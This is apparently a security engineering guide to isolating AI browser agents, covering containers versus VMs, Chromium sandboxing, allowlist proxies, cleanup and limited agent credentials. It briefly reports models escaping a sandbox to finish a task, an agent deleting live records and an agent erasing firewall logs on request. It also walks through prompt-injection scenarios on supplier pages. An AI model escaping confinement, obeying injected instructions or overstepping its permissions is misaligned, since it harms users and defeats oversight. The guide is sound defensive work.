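- Process isolation restricts a single process and what it can open. It is light enough for coding agents that run many short commands, and GitHub's Copilot command-line agent uses it.
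- Session isolation runs the agent under its own Windows user account, away from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices. Windows records the agent's actions under that account, so an investigator can tell them from the user's.

Session isolation suits a browser agent better, because the agent can't reach the windows the user has open. But Microsoft said the initial release would support only non-interactive sessions, which have no desktop for an agent to see. At the time, Microsoft planned to add microVMs and Linux containers.

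MXC became generally available in October. Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of an agent that is updating a website and can read the production server's configuration. The agent might try to change the configuration to finish faster, but MXC blocks the change because the policy is outside the agent's control. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reported on 9 October that MXC policies would come "soon" to Intune, Microsoft's tool for centrally managing company computers.

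In September, Windows gained another way to run Linux containers, through WSL, the part of Windows that runs Linux programs. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *WSL containers are generally available on Windows* that administrators can use Intune to turn these containers off or restrict them to approved sources.

An administrator still has to check what runs inside the container. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a local setup in which the agent runs in the user's session, while its tool calls and code can run in containers. If the agent's browser also runs in the user's session, with the user's profile, MXC may protect the files but leave every login exposed.

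Microsoft's Windows 365 for Agents, which was generally available by June, keeps the agent completely separate from the user's computer. The agent works on a Cloud PC, a Windows machine in Microsoft's data centres that the customer manages through Intune and can discard after a compromise. Of Microsoft's options, this best suits an agent that needs a full Windows desktop. The agent still needs its own account on each site it uses.

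### Is a container enough?

Security specialists disagree about whether an agent needs a virtual machine. NVIDIA's security team argues for one because containers share the host's kernel. Agents routinely write and run code, so an attacker who influences an agent in a container can have it run code that exploits a kernel flaw and potentially take over the whole machine. NVIDIA prefers gVisor to an ordinary container but considers its guarantees potentially weaker than those of full virtualisation. Anthropic has seen its own models escape a sandbox to complete a task, and Microsoft points to research suggesting that models are getting better at escaping.

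However, a virtual machine is harder to set up and monitor than a container, costs more to run in large numbers, and does nothing to prevent the most likely losses. NVIDIA lists restrictions on network access and file writes as mandatory, but virtualisation only as recommended. Anthropic accepts any container or virtual machine for running Claude Code unattended, and recommends a virtual machine only for organisations whose policies require a separate kernel or whose compliance rules no lighter option meets. In Anthropic's experience, the hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp have been dependable, but the allowlist proxy it wrote itself failed. A developer with a week to improve isolation might therefore gain more from testing the proxy than from replacing a container with a virtual machine.

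A web page can give an attacker a way to reach the kernel even if the browser agent only clicks and types and runs no code of its own. Every page can run scripts, and a hostile one may exploit a browser flaw to take over the process it runs in, as in Lee and colleagues' tests. Chrome's own sandbox is the next obstacle, but developers often turn it off inside a container because it needs permissions that the container withholds. Anthropic's command sandbox has a similar problem and needs a weaker mode in some containers. A browser in a badly configured container can therefore have less protection than the same browser on an ordinary desktop.

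Cost is now a weaker reason to choose a container over a virtual machine. Docker, the company that popularised containers, offers a free product that runs an agent in a microVM. On Macs and Windows computers, Docker's desktop software already runs Linux containers inside a virtual machine, so they share that virtual machine's kernel rather than the laptop's. The choice matters most on a Linux server, where containers normally share the server's own kernel.

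The choice should depend on how far the content the agent reads can be trusted and who else uses the machine. An ordinary container is enough for an agent that visits a few sites the company controls, on a host with nothing else of value. An agent that reads the open web or strangers' email, opens downloads or runs code should have a virtual machine if the host holds anything the company would mind losing. A rented cloud machine that runs only this agent already meets this requirement, even if the browser runs in a container.

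Isolation should be stronger when several customers share a host, because a hostile page opened in one customer's session could expose another customer's data. Each customer should have a separate virtual machine or microVM. Anthropic's use of gVisor for claude.ai shows that a company can run a large service without a virtual machine for each user, but Anthropic also has staff to review the network and internal services around it. A smaller company that can't do those reviews should pay for microVMs or rent browsers from a provider that uses them.

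## Setting up and removing the agent's browser environment

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a working environment that an engineer can copy. Both use Docker, which starts containers from a saved file system called an image, but most of the steps also apply to a virtual machine. OpenAI's environment is the safer starting point because it keeps more valuable material outside the container.

### The two reference environments

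OpenAI's isolated desktop example has two containers. One runs a Linux desktop for the agent, and the other runs a viewer that shows the desktop in the engineer's own browser. The desktop is on an internal network with no route to the outside. The program that communicates with the model runs on the host, the computer that runs the containers. Only that program reads the API key, the secret that lets it use the model at the company's expense.

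Anthropic's reference container holds a virtual display, a Linux desktop, Firefox, LibreOffice and the agent loop. The loop needs an API key, so the key is in the container too. When Anthropic released the container in October 2024, Willison published the command that starts it, and the project's instructions, *Computer use demo*, use the same settings.

| | OpenAI's isolated desktop | Anthropic's reference container |
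|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | On the host | In the container |
| API key | On the host | In the container's environment variables |
| Host folders shared | None | A settings folder, which can also store the key |
| Outbound network | None | Unrestricted |
| Ports open on the host | One, for this computer only | Four |

Docker opens a port on all of the host's network addresses unless the command names one, so a colleague on the same network may be able to reach the agent's desktop. An agent that can run commands in Anthropic's container could also read the API key and send it anywhere. Modal, a cloud provider, has a guide to running the container on its servers, and the setup it describes has both weaknesses. The design suits a demonstration, but an engineer should move the agent loop and the key out of the container before using it for real work.

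### Image, user, files and environment variables

The image should start from an official base and add only the browser and the programs the task needs. The example image from Agent Sandbox, the Kubernetes project, contains little more than Chromium, the software to control it and an ordinary user account. The common mistake is to save an image from a container that someone has already used. If that person had signed in to a site, every container created from the image starts with their cookies. Specifying the exact browser version makes each build the same, but the image needs frequent rebuilds with newer versions, which fix flaws in older ones.

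Running everything in the container as an ordinary user is safer than running it as root, the administrator account, because an attacker who takes over a program running as root has more ways to attack the kernel. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives a hardened Docker command that sets an ordinary user, removes all Linux capabilities, and prevents programs from gaining new privileges. The command also makes the file system read-only, apart from temporary folders that disappear when the container stops.

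The agent's container should not have access to the user's home directory, any credentials or the Docker socket, which is the file through which programs give Docker commands. A program that can write to the socket can start a second container with access to the host's whole disk, so sharing it removes the isolation completely. The agent can also read any secrets in a project folder shared as read-only, a more common setup that engineers assume is safe. Anthropic's list of likely secrets includes `.env` files, cloud credentials and private keys.

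The browser should start with no environment variables, because a program normally inherits these named values from whatever started it, and developers often keep passwords and keys in them. OpenAI's examples pass an empty set. A browser that draws on a virtual display then fails to start, because it needs one variable to find the display. The engineer should add back only that variable.

Emptying the browser's environment doesn't protect secrets held by the program that started it. An agent that can run scripts in that program can read those secrets. OpenAI therefore recommends running the model's code in a container or virtual machine separate from the program that holds the API key. It warns that the restricted modes of Node.js and Python are not security boundaries.

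### The browser's own sandbox

Chromium runs each page's code in a restricted process. On Linux, according to the Chromium project, this process has its own network and process namespaces, so it cannot open a connection directly or see other programs. Its root directory is empty and read-only. A hostile page that exploits a browser flaw remains confined to that process.

With the sandbox off, the same attacker can do anything in the container that the account running the browser can do, including reading cookies and downloads and contacting anything the network rules allow. The container still protects the host, but it doesn't protect the agent's logins, which are stored inside it.

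Guides turn off Chromium's sandbox because it conflicts with Docker. Chromium has to create new namespaces for the sandbox, but Docker's default system-call filter blocks this, and root can't use the sandbox. The browser then won't start, and the quickest fix is the `--no-sandbox` option. *Chrome CDP*, a guide from the hosting company Tensorlake, suggests the option for namespace errors. *Run Chromium and Chrome in a sandbox*, from another host, Freestyle, includes it in the standard start-up command.

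Playwright, the browser-automation library in many of OpenAI's examples, also leaves the sandbox off by default. Playwright's *fix*, the note published when this became the default, says that most users struggled with the Docker settings and turned the sandbox off anyway. Playwright's *BrowserType* shows that the default still applies, even on computers where the sandbox would work. An engineer has to turn the sandbox on, as OpenAI does in its quick-start examples.

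For untrusted sites, Playwright's *Docker* gives the safer solution of running the browser as an ordinary user, with Docker's default system-call filter widened to permit creating namespaces. The default filter allows `chroot`, a call the sandbox uses, only with a capability that Anthropic's command removes. An engineer who uses the widened filter with that command may have to allow `chroot` by name.

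Allowing namespaces can expose more of the kernel to programs outside the browser's sandbox, according to the documentation for Puppeteer, a similar library. It is usually still worthwhile for an agent that only browses, because web pages are the most likely source of hostile code. If the agent also runs its own code, gVisor or a virtual machine limits the added risk.

Chromium also needs more shared memory than Docker provides by default. Playwright recommends the option `--ipc=host`, which solves this by letting the container share the host's channels for communication between programs, but it weakens the isolation unnecessarily. Browserless' *Three ways you can run Playwright in Docker* instead raises the container's own limit from 64 MB to 2 GB.

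### Extensions and local files

A new profile has no extensions and should stay that way. The usual mistakes are installing a password manager for convenience and signing the browser in to a Google account, which can bring in the owner's extensions and passwords. OpenClaw's *Browser control* recommends turning off sync and password managers in the agent's profile.

A browser can also display local files through addresses that begin with `file://`. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* tells developers to refuse the model's requests to open any address that isn't http or https. By default, the tool also withholds the actions that upload files and run scripts. The address check works only if every navigation passes through it. An agent that controls a whole desktop can type a `file://` address into the browser, so the engineer should also block those addresses in the browser's policy. Despite its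 name, Chromium's `--disable-file-system` option turns off a storage feature that websites use and does not block `file://` addresses.

### The outbound allowlist

The allowlist should be enforced outside the container, where software that takes over the browser cannot change it. Anthropic's command gives the container no network, so it can connect to the outside only through a socket to a proxy on the host. Putting the container on an internal network with only the proxy has the same effect.

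Telling programs to use a proxy is not enough, because some ignore the setting. Anthropic gives the example of Node.js, whose built-in fetch function ignores it by default. The request from such a program fails unless the container has another route to the internet, in which case it bypasses the allowlist without anyone noticing. A browser started with no environment variables won't inherit the proxy's address, so the engineer has to set it in the browser's launch options.

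For an encrypted page, a well-built proxy works as follows:

1. The browser asks the proxy to connect to a named host and port, such as `portal.supplier.example` on port 443.
2. The proxy compares the name and port with the allowlist.
3. It looks up the host's IP address and refuses if the address is internal.
4. It connects to the address it has just checked. If it looked up the name a second time, an attacker who controlled the name could return a different address.
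5. The browser and the site set up encryption, and the proxy passes on data that it cannot read.

The proxy identifies the requested site only by the name the browser gives it. Many sites share the servers of large content delivery networks, so hostile code can name an allowed site when it opens the connection and then request a different one inside the encrypted traffic, a technique called domain fronting. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can compare the two names, and can also limit which pages and types of request are allowed. The engineer has to install the proxy's certificate in the container, and the proxy can then read every password and cookie that passes through, so it needs as much protection as the accounts do.

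Exact host names are safer than patterns. A pattern such as `*.example.com` covers every present and future host under that name, and some companies let customers publish pages on such hosts.

When a site redirects the browser, the browser makes a new request and the proxy checks the new host, so a redirect to an unlisted site fails. A check in the agent's "open this page" function is much weaker because it examines the first address but may miss redirects, clicked links, and the images and scripts that a page loads.

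Legitimate redirects also fail at first, because a site may keep its login page, scripts and downloads on different hosts. The engineer can do a trial run, check which hosts the proxy refused, and allow each one only after finding out who controls it. Allowing every host requested in the trial run would also allow those of advertising and analytics companies.

### Metadata addresses and internal hosts

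Most cloud machines can fetch temporary credentials for the company's cloud account from the metadata address, 169.254.169.254. This address needs an explicit block even when an allowlist permits only public names.

The owner of an allowed domain name could point it at the metadata address or a server in the company's network. The proxy may also reach places that the container can't. If it runs in the company's cloud, the requests it forwards come from a trusted machine, which makes the proxy a confused deputy. Cloud firewalls don't always help. AWS's security groups, for example, don't filter requests to the metadata address.

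Clawddesk, a small agent product, checks a fixed list of forbidden addresses before it consults the allowlist, so no allowlist entry can override it. This is a good design because people tend to widen an allowlist under pressure after a task fails. The forbidden list should cover the private, loopback and link-local ranges in both IPv4 and IPv6. The proxy should compare addresses as numbers, not text, because 2130706433 is another way to write 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself.

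### Viewer and debugging ports

Anyone who watches the agent through a viewer can usually control the desktop too. The browser's debugging port is at least as sensitive, because it exposes every cookie and has no password. It is safest to open neither the viewer's port nor the debugging port. OpenAI's second desktop recipe needs no open ports because it sends actions and collects screenshots through Docker's command for running programs in a container.

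If someone has to watch, the viewer should be bound to 127.0.0.1, which only programs on the same computer can reach. OpenAI's example does this without a password. OpenAI warns that other people with accounts on the computer can still connect, so this setup is suitable only for a machine with one trusted user. A shared service needs authentication for each session. Anthropic advises treating connections to local ports as cautiously as connections from the internet, after researchers reported flaws in Claude Code that relied on misplaced trust in local input.

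Recent versions of Chromium accept debugging connections only from the same machine, even if the start-up command allows others, but a hosting platform can automatically undo this protection. isorun's *Computer Use (CDP + VNC)* describes a service that detects the restriction and forwards the debugging port to a web address reachable from outside the machine. Anyone who can use that address may be able to control the browser, so the engineer should check what authentication the platform requires.

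### Step, time and cost limits

Limits on the number of steps stop an agent that is stuck in a loop from running up costs, and give a misled agent less time to do harm. Anthropic's sample loop stops after 10 rounds. OpenAI's samples stop after 6 or 20 model replies, depending on the task.

When the model writes scripts, a limit on its replies does not limit its actions, because one script can take many actions. The environment therefore also needs its own time limit. OpenAI warns that the 30-second timeout in one of its samples only ends the wait for an answer, and the script may keep running. The program on the host should be able to stop the container in which the script runs.

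Anthropic's hardened command also limits the container to 2 GB of memory, two processor cores and 100 processes. Anthropic chose these limits for coding agents. Linux counts every thread towards the process limit, and a browser can easily use more than 100 threads, so pages may crash if an engineer copies the command unchanged. The right fix is to raise only the process limit.

### Exporting results and destroying the environment

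Operators should decide before the run which files should leave the environment, and a program on the host should copy only those. If the container writes directly to a shared company folder, a malicious download can reach colleagues before anyone has checked it. The program needs to copy downloads before the browser session that made them closes, because Playwright deletes them at that point.

Developers also have to copy logs out of the environment before removing it. Anthropic warns that shutting down a container deletes the agent's transcript unless the developer stores it elsewhere. Full recordings of network traffic can contain session cookies, so they need the same protection as passwords.

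Before closing the browser, the program should log out of each site, because destroying the container does not end the session on the site's server. It should then remove the container, its network and its storage. The program should do this even when the task fails, because a crashed run may leave a signed-in browser open. With a hosted browser, OpenAI recommends setting a session timeout, and checking the provider's dashboard if the clean-up fails.

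OpenAI's clean-up command removes the container but leaves the image and any files saved on the host. Docker volumes, which are stored separately from the container, can also remain. Docker's *Configure Claude Code* describes a sandbox that keeps the user's Anthropic credentials in a volume, so they remain after the sandbox is deleted and are available to every later sandbox. The user doesn't have to enter the key again, but the environment is not fully disposable.

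### What survives between runs

If the engineer reuses the browser for another task, it can retain much more than cookies. According to *Browser Agent Session Bleed*, an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, most home-made reset routines clear only the cookies and page storage.

| What remains | What the next task could get | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Cookies | The previous user's login | Deleting the profile |
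| Page storage and site databases | Login tokens and offline copies of data | Deleting the profile |
| Service workers and their caches | The previous user's pages | Deleting the profile |
| The browser's ordinary cache | Signed-in pages loaded from disk | Deleting the profile |
| Autofill and extension data | Addresses, payment cards, passwords | Deleting the profile |
| Downloads | The previous task's files | Deleting the download folder |
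| Clipboard | Any text that someone copied | Ending the desktop session |

A service worker is a script that a website installs in the browser, where it can answer the site's requests without using the network. It can therefore show the next user a private page even after the cookies are gone, and the outbound proxy won't record a request. The clipboard belongs to the desktop rather than the browser, so an agent using a new profile can still paste a password copied during the last task.

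### One environment per task or a warm pool

Companies reuse browsers because starting a new one takes time. A fresh Chromium with its extensions takes eight seconds to start, according to the blog post, while users may expect a response within two. Engineers therefore keep a pool of running browsers, assign one to each task and return it to the pool afterwards.

Suppose an agent finishes work in one customer's sales system and returns its browser to the pool. Less than a second later, another customer's task receives the same browser and opens the same sales system. The site accepts the first customer's cookie, and the agent reads or changes the wrong company's records. The log shows a successful page load and action, so nothing triggers an alert. The post describes this type of failure without documenting a particular incident, but the failure follows directly from how cookies work.

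Playwright can create several contexts within one browser, each with its own cookies and storage. Using a new context for each task keeps this data separate and adds little overhead, provided that the program actually creates a new context each time and destroys the old one. The contexts still share one browser program, so a hostile page that takes over the browser could reach the others. Contexts are reasonable for separating one company's own tasks, but different customers should have separate environments. hi120ki's *Agent platform security checklist* also recommends giving each session a dedicated environment and destroying it at the end.

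A pool can be fast and safe if each environment is used only once. The company starts clean environments in advance, gives each to one task, and destroys it afterwards. Suppose 30 tasks arrive per minute at random and an environment takes eight seconds to start. On average, 30 × 8 ÷ 60 = 4 replacements are starting at any moment. If the company aims to keep ten environments ready, fewer than 1% of tasks will find none available. At 2 GB each, those ten need 20 GB of memory, a modest amount for avoiding reuse.

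The environments in the pool must be clean as well as new. Tensorlake offers to copy a "warmed-up" Chrome profile, including its cookies, history and extensions, to many agents. This is useful when one customer runs parallel tasks on one site. But if the original profile contains a login and the copies go to different customers, those customers will all share that login.

### Example: collecting invoices from one supplier

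eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Its Own Browser for Web Tasks* mentions collecting invoices as one job for a disposable agent browser. In a hypothetical example, a company's agent downloads about 12 invoices a month from a supplier's website, using an account that can only view and download invoices.

The agent loop and the API key stay on the host. A small program in the container controls the browser, and the host passes it each action through Docker.

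| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| User | An ordinary user with no capabilities |
| File system | Read-only, with temporary folders of 500 MB for the browser profile and 100 MB for `/tmp` |
| Mounts | One empty host folder, `/srv/invoices/run-12/out`, which the container sees as `/out` |
| Browser | New profile, sandbox on, no extensions, `file://` blocked, only the display variable set |
| Network | Internal, with the proxy as the only way out |
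| Allowed hosts | `portal.supplier.example` and `files.supplier.example`, port 443 only |
| Always refused | Private, loopback, link-local and metadata addresses |
| Open ports | None |
| Task limits | 60 model replies, 10 minutes, $2.50 |
| Machine limits | 4 GB of memory, including 1 GB of shared memory; 2 cores; 500 processes |
| Export path | `/srv/invoices/accepted/2026-12` |

The engineer found the second host in a trial run, when the "Download" button redirected the browser there and the proxy blocked the request. The supplier controls that host, so the engineer added it to the list. If the supplier had kept its files on a general cloud-storage host, allowing that host would also have let the agent upload data to a stranger's storage. The engineer would then have needed a decrypting proxy that allowed only downloads from the supplier's folder. The model provider's host is not on the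 list, because the agent loop contacts the model from outside the container. This closes the route by which a file could leave Claude Cowork through Anthropic's interface.

The limits leave some room for mistakes. If signing in and finding the list takes 6 replies and each invoice takes 3, the task needs 6 + (12 × 3) = 42 replies. At five seconds and an assumed $0.04 per reply, that takes three and a half minutes and costs $1.68. The full 60 replies would cost $2.40.

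When the agent reports that it is done, a program on the host checks `/out`. It accepts at most 20 files, and only PDFs under 5 MB whose names consist of "INV-" and a number. It refuses symbolic links, which a compromised container could use to make the program copy a private file from the host. It also compares the number of invoices with the number on the supplier's list, since the agent's report could be wrong. It then moves the accepted files to the export path, where the accounting staff still treat them as documents from outside.

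The host program then has the browser log out, saves the action log and the proxy's log, and removes the container, the network and the run's folder. If the task reaches a limit or crashes, the program skips the export but still saves the logs and removes everything else. The browser may not have logged out in that case, so someone should end the session from the supplier's account page.

Suppose an invoice page contains an instruction for the agent to send the invoices to another website. If the agent obeys, the proxy blocks the connection and records the attempt. If the instruction is instead to change the company's contact address on the supplier's portal, the proxy lets the request through because the portal is an allowed host. The change fails only because the account doesn't have permission to edit that address.

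## Giving the agent test accounts and limited credentials

What an agent can do on a website depends on the account it signs in with, so whoever sets up the agent should choose the account as carefully as the machine it runs on. The five choices are ordered from safest to most dangerous.

| Account | What a mistake can damage | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Test system with made-up data | Only the test system | Building the agent and trying it on hostile pages |
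| Staging copy of the real system | The copy, and anything it is still connected to | Trying the agent on realistic pages |
| Agent account in production, read-only | Confidentiality | Look-ups, reports, and drafts that a person enters |
| Agent account in production, narrow write access | The records it can change | Repetitive changes that staff can undo |
| A person's own account | Anything that person can change | One task, with the person watching |

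Production is the live system that customers and staff depend on. Staging is a copy of it where a company tries out changes before releasing them. An agent that tests a new checkout page can stay in staging permanently. An agent that collects real invoices will eventually need a production account, but its developers can build it in staging first.

Read-only access can still do harm, because an injected instruction could make the agent pass what it reads to an attacker. Some services also let a "viewer" export the whole customer list, so the administrator should sign in with the role and check what it can see and export.

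The last row is for a site that offers no alternative to sharing credentials. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 27 August 2026 post on agent identity, calls credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts" because it removes the link between an action and whoever took it. If the task justifies losing that link, the person should sign in to that one site in a clean profile, watch the agent work, and sign out at the end.

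### What makes an account non-production

An account is non-production if nothing its user does can affect a real customer, payment or operation. A "test user" in the live customer database doesn't qualify, because it can email customers like any other user. Replit's agent could delete live records because nothing separated development from production.

Staging systems usually start as copies of production and tend to keep some of its connections, five of which cause most of the problems.

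The staging site may use the company's ordinary single sign-on to avoid maintaining a second list of users. Signing in to staging then also gives the agent access to every production application assigned to the account. A separate identity provider for test systems prevents this, as does an agent identity with access only to staging. A tester can check this by signing in to staging as the agent and opening a production application in the next tab. If it opens without a password prompt, the account has production access. Production may also accept a staging session cookie if the two systems share a parent domain and a session-signing key.

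Engineers often fill staging environments with a copy of the production database, because made-up records lack the unusual cases that break software. The agent then reads real names and addresses in a system with weaker protection than production. Replacing the names is not enough if customers have typed their details into free-text notes, which can also contain injected instructions from strangers. Generating the data and adding the unusual cases by hand is safer.

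A staging server's settings may still contain production keys, such as the live key for a delivery company. If the agent presses "Dispatch" on a test order, the server uses that key and a real van arrives, even though the agent never sees the key. Each connected service needs a separate test key, and the staging network should block connections to production systems.

Test email can reach real people. A staging system with copied customer addresses may email a thousand customers about an order that doesn't exist. Developers can route all outgoing mail to a program that stores messages without delivering them, and do the same for text messages and calendar invitations. Even an invented address may belong to someone, but addresses at `example.com` are safe because internet standards reserve that name for examples.

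The staging and production systems may share one payment account. Payment providers commonly offer a test mode with separate keys and test card numbers, but a staging server with the live keys will issue real refunds. The agent also shouldn't sign in to the provider's dashboard if its account can switch from test mode to live.

### Creating an agent account

Much of the work companies want agents to do involves real records, so an agent eventually needs a production account. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend keeping a register of agents and their approved roles. The company should refuse access to any agent that isn't on the register, and regularly compare the register with the agents actually running.

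In this invented example, a company wants an agent to sort the enquiries that customers send to its help desk.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Name | `agent-ticket-sorting`, which no person or other agent uses |
| Role | Read tickets in the "General enquiries" queue |
| Withheld | Replies, refunds, exports, user management, access keys, application approvals |
| Sign-in | Its own password and second factor, which the agent can't read |
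| Account recovery | Through a mailbox the agent can't open |
| Session | One hour at most, whether or not the agent is active |
| Spending | No stored payment method |
| Logs | Copied to a system where the agent has no account |
| Owner | The help-desk manager, with a named deputy |
| End date | 31 March 2027, unless the owner renews it |

Copying an employee's role is the quickest way to create such an account, but it usually gives the agent far more access than it needs. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls for the Kiro outage, and copying a role risks the same mistake. It is better to start with no permissions, have a person do the task by hand in the new account, and add a permission only when a step fails without it. The account should also stay out of staff groups. If someone later gives the "Help desk" group permission to issue refunds, an agent in that group gets it too, even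 if nobody intended that.

Test accounts and limited credentials work when the task is narrow. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask, in the draft NIST paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, but they leave the question open. A general assistant that might do anything has no obvious minimum set of permissions, so a company can partly avoid the problem by giving separate jobs to separate agents.

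The agencies say that agents should not be able to change their own privileges. An account without the "Administrator" role may still be able to do so indirectly if it can invite users, join groups or create access keys, so withholding admin rights means restricting these permissions too.

The agencies also advise replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. A website password is a permanent secret, but the company can get a similar result by enabling the account just before each run and disabling it afterwards. If the agent runs for 20 minutes a day, the account is enabled about 1.4% of the time. The program that enables and disables the account must run outside the agent's environment. Security vendors call this approach just-in-time access, and SC Media's *AI agents make identity the front line of enterprise security* (2026) lists it among the industry's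 next steps.

An agent that buys things should have a spending cap it can't change, such as a limit on a payment card issued for its purchases. The cap has to cover total spending over a period as well as each purchase. With only a $200 limit per order, an agent could spend $10,000 by placing 50 orders.

A separate account gives the agent its own entries in the site's log, but those entries are useful only if the agent can't alter them. The agencies describe an agent that installs security updates and has broad write access to company computers. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies therefore recommend giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs before it is carried out.

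The account's owner is responsible for what the agent does and decides whether it still needs the account. In the agencies' procurement agent example, the company reviewed permissions only at deployment, and the permissions stayed broad as other systems came to rely on the agent. An end date on the account forces another review. If the owner leaves the company and nobody takes over, the account should expire.

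### Sites with one powerful role

Many smaller services have only one kind of login, so anyone who can download a supplier's invoices can also change the bank details and close the account. The company can't restrict the agent by choosing a role on these services, but it may be able to avoid giving the agent the login at all.

A scheduled export is often enough. If the service can email a monthly statement to a dedicated address, the agent can work from that file. An API may offer narrower permissions than the website, but this needs checking, because NIST warns that simple API keys often give broad access to everything the keys protect. A company can also open a second workspace that contains only the records the agent needs, so that even full control of it gives the agent little power. For a monthly task, a person can download the files in five minutes and leave the agent to sort them.

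If none of these works, the company can put a program between the agent and the site to allow only certain requests, though this takes more effort to build and maintain. Without such a program, the agent should use the login only under supervision.

### Terms of service

A service's terms may forbid automated access, shared logins, or more than one account per person. An agent account can break any of these rules, and the provider may then suspend the account or the company's whole subscription. The administrator should read the terms before creating the account and ask the provider in writing if they are unclear. Some providers will sell an extra seat for the agent or point the company to an API.

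Letting the agent use an employee's login still breaks the rule against automation, and a suspension would then lock out the employee. The provider might never notice. NIST says that consumer services may struggle to tell an agent from a person, especially when the person has shared their credentials. A better solution may come from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. It is looking at credentials for agents that a service could link to a particular user, but NIST describes that work as being in its early phases.

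### Signing in without showing the agent the password

Someone has to sign the agent in to whichever account it uses. Until recently, users mostly either pasted the password into the conversation, where the model could read it, or stopped to sign in by hand each time, according to SiliconANGLE's *1Password brings secure credential access to Anthropic’s Claude* (2026). Pasting is the worst option because the password stays in the agent's interaction history, and an injected instruction on a later page could get the agent to reveal it. An agent may also request a password in the chat when it gets stuck, and the user should refuse.

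Signing in by hand is still a good method. The person takes control of the agent's browser, enters the password and second factor, and hands the browser back. This works on almost any site and needs no new product. The program that runs the agent must stop taking screenshots while the person signs in, because a six-digit code is usually visible even though the password may appear only as dots. The method works poorly when sessions are short, since an agent that works an eight-hour day with a one-hour session limit needs eight sign-ins.

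#### 1Password for Agents

A password manager can fill in the login form without showing the password to the model. 1Password introduced this for Anthropic's Claude on 16 July 2026. 1Password describes the process in its security documentation:

1. The Claude desktop app asks to pair with the 1Password app. 1Password checks the app's code signature, which shows that Anthropic published it, and the user confirms.
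2. Each new agent session receives its own cryptographic keys, so one session can't use a login that the user approved for another.
3. At a login page, Claude names the site and can give a short reason for the request.
4. The 1Password app shows the user the matching logins. The user approves one, picks another or refuses.
5. Claude stops reading the page while 1Password's browser extension fills in the form, submits it and checks that the submission worked. If it failed, the extension clears the fields before Claude looks again.
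6. The extension deletes its copy of the login when the task ends or the browser closes, and after nine hours in any case.

Claude sees the login's title, the username and the site's address, but not the password. The extension fills a login only into pages that match the site saved with it, so it won't fill one into a convincing copy of a bank's login page at another address, which might fool a person. The extension also removes its own buttons and suggestions from any tab the agent is controlling, and 1Password records each approval in the account's usage history.

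The user's approval is a weaker protection. The agent writes the reason shown in the approval prompt, and an agent that has followed an injected instruction may write a plausible one. NIST warns that people who see too many requests start to click "allow" without thinking. The user may also approve the wrong login if the vault contains both the agent's and the administrator's logins for the same site. Keeping the agent's logins in a separate 1Password account, and pairing Claude only with that account, prevents this mistake.

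On 22 October 2026, 1Password (2026) announced 1Password for Agents, which extends the idea to agents from Meta, OpenAI and others. The agent proves its identity with a digital key, the person approves the request on their own device, and 1Password fills in the form. Not every connection was ready at launch. The product page had a waitlist, and Anthropic's product chief said the connection to Claude Duet, Anthropic's workplace agent, would come "soon".

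The partners include Browserbase, which runs browsers for agents on its own servers. 1Password had offered early access to credential filling there since October 2025. For isolation, this is more useful than the desktop version, which needs the 1Password and Claude extensions in a browser on the user's own computer. If the user installs both in their everyday profile, 1Password protects the password for one site, but Claude can use every other site where the user is already signed in.

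Methods that need a person's approval don't suit an agent that runs overnight, because nobody is awake to give it. The company instead needs a service that releases a credential under a fixed rule, such as one login for one site between 2 and 3 a.m. The rule has to be narrow because no person will check the request.

#### Browser Use's control plane

A service outside the agent's environment can also hold the credential and use it on the agent's behalf. Browser Use, which runs millions of web agents for customers, does this with its own keys. According to *How We Built Secure, Scalable Agent Sandbox Infrastructure* (Cundric, 2026), the company first ran the agent loop on its main server and isolated only the code the agent wrote. Agents that used a lot of memory slowed the server down, and every server update killed the running agents. The company then moved the whole agent into a microVM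 and kept the secrets out of it.

The microVM starts with only a session token, a session number, and the address of the control plane, a service that holds the real credentials. To get a reply from the model, the agent sends its new messages and the token to the control plane. The control plane checks that the session is still active, adds the earlier conversation from its database, and calls the model with the company's key. It also limits costs. To save a file, the agent requests a temporary upload link that works only for its own session, so it never holds a key to the company's cloud storage.

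In OpenAI's isolated desktop, the agent loop stays on the host with the API key. Browser Use shows that the loop can run inside the environment as long as the key stays outside. This design adds a network connection for each operation and requires running three services instead of one. Cundric considers the added delay negligible compared with the time the model takes to reply.

Cundric concludes that an agent should have "nothing worth stealing and nothing worth preserving". The design comes close to meeting that standard for the company's own keys. Hostile code in the microVM could still use the session token to run up model costs, but only up to the limit, and the token doesn't work from outside the company's private network.

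Cundric doesn't discuss website logins. When an agent's browser signs in to a customer's sales system, it receives a session cookie that is valuable to an attacker. To keep the cookie out of the agent's environment, an outside proxy would have to store it and add it to each request. This approach is practical for an API that accepts a single token, but much harder for an ordinary website, where the proxy has to decrypt the traffic and keep up with every cookie the site changes.

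### A hidden password doesn't limit the session

All of these methods protect the password, but none restricts what the agent does after signing in. 1Password says its guarantees cover how it stores, approves and fills in credentials, "not the agent's behavior once a session exists".

If 1Password signs an agent in to a cloud console as an administrator without exposing the password to the model, an injected instruction can still make the agent create a user account for the attacker. Changing the administrator's password won't remove that account.

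Suppose a developer pastes the password of `agent-ticket-sorting` into the chat and an attacker obtains it. The attacker still needs the second factor, and even then can read only one queue of enquiries. This would be a data breach, but a much less serious one than losing control of the console. So a company with time for only one improvement should restrict the account rather than buy a tool to hide the password.

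1Password's nine-hour limit applies to its extension's copy of the login. The website sets the length of its own session, so the agent can stay signed in long after the extension has deleted its copy.

### Official guidance in 2026

The most complete official advice is the agencies' joint guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. Besides measures for identities and permissions, it recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, a limit that few vendors mention. Read literally, this rules out an agent that sorts customers' email, since the messages contain personal information. Many companies will use agents for riskier tasks than the agencies advise. They should record who accepted the risk, which the guidance also recommends.

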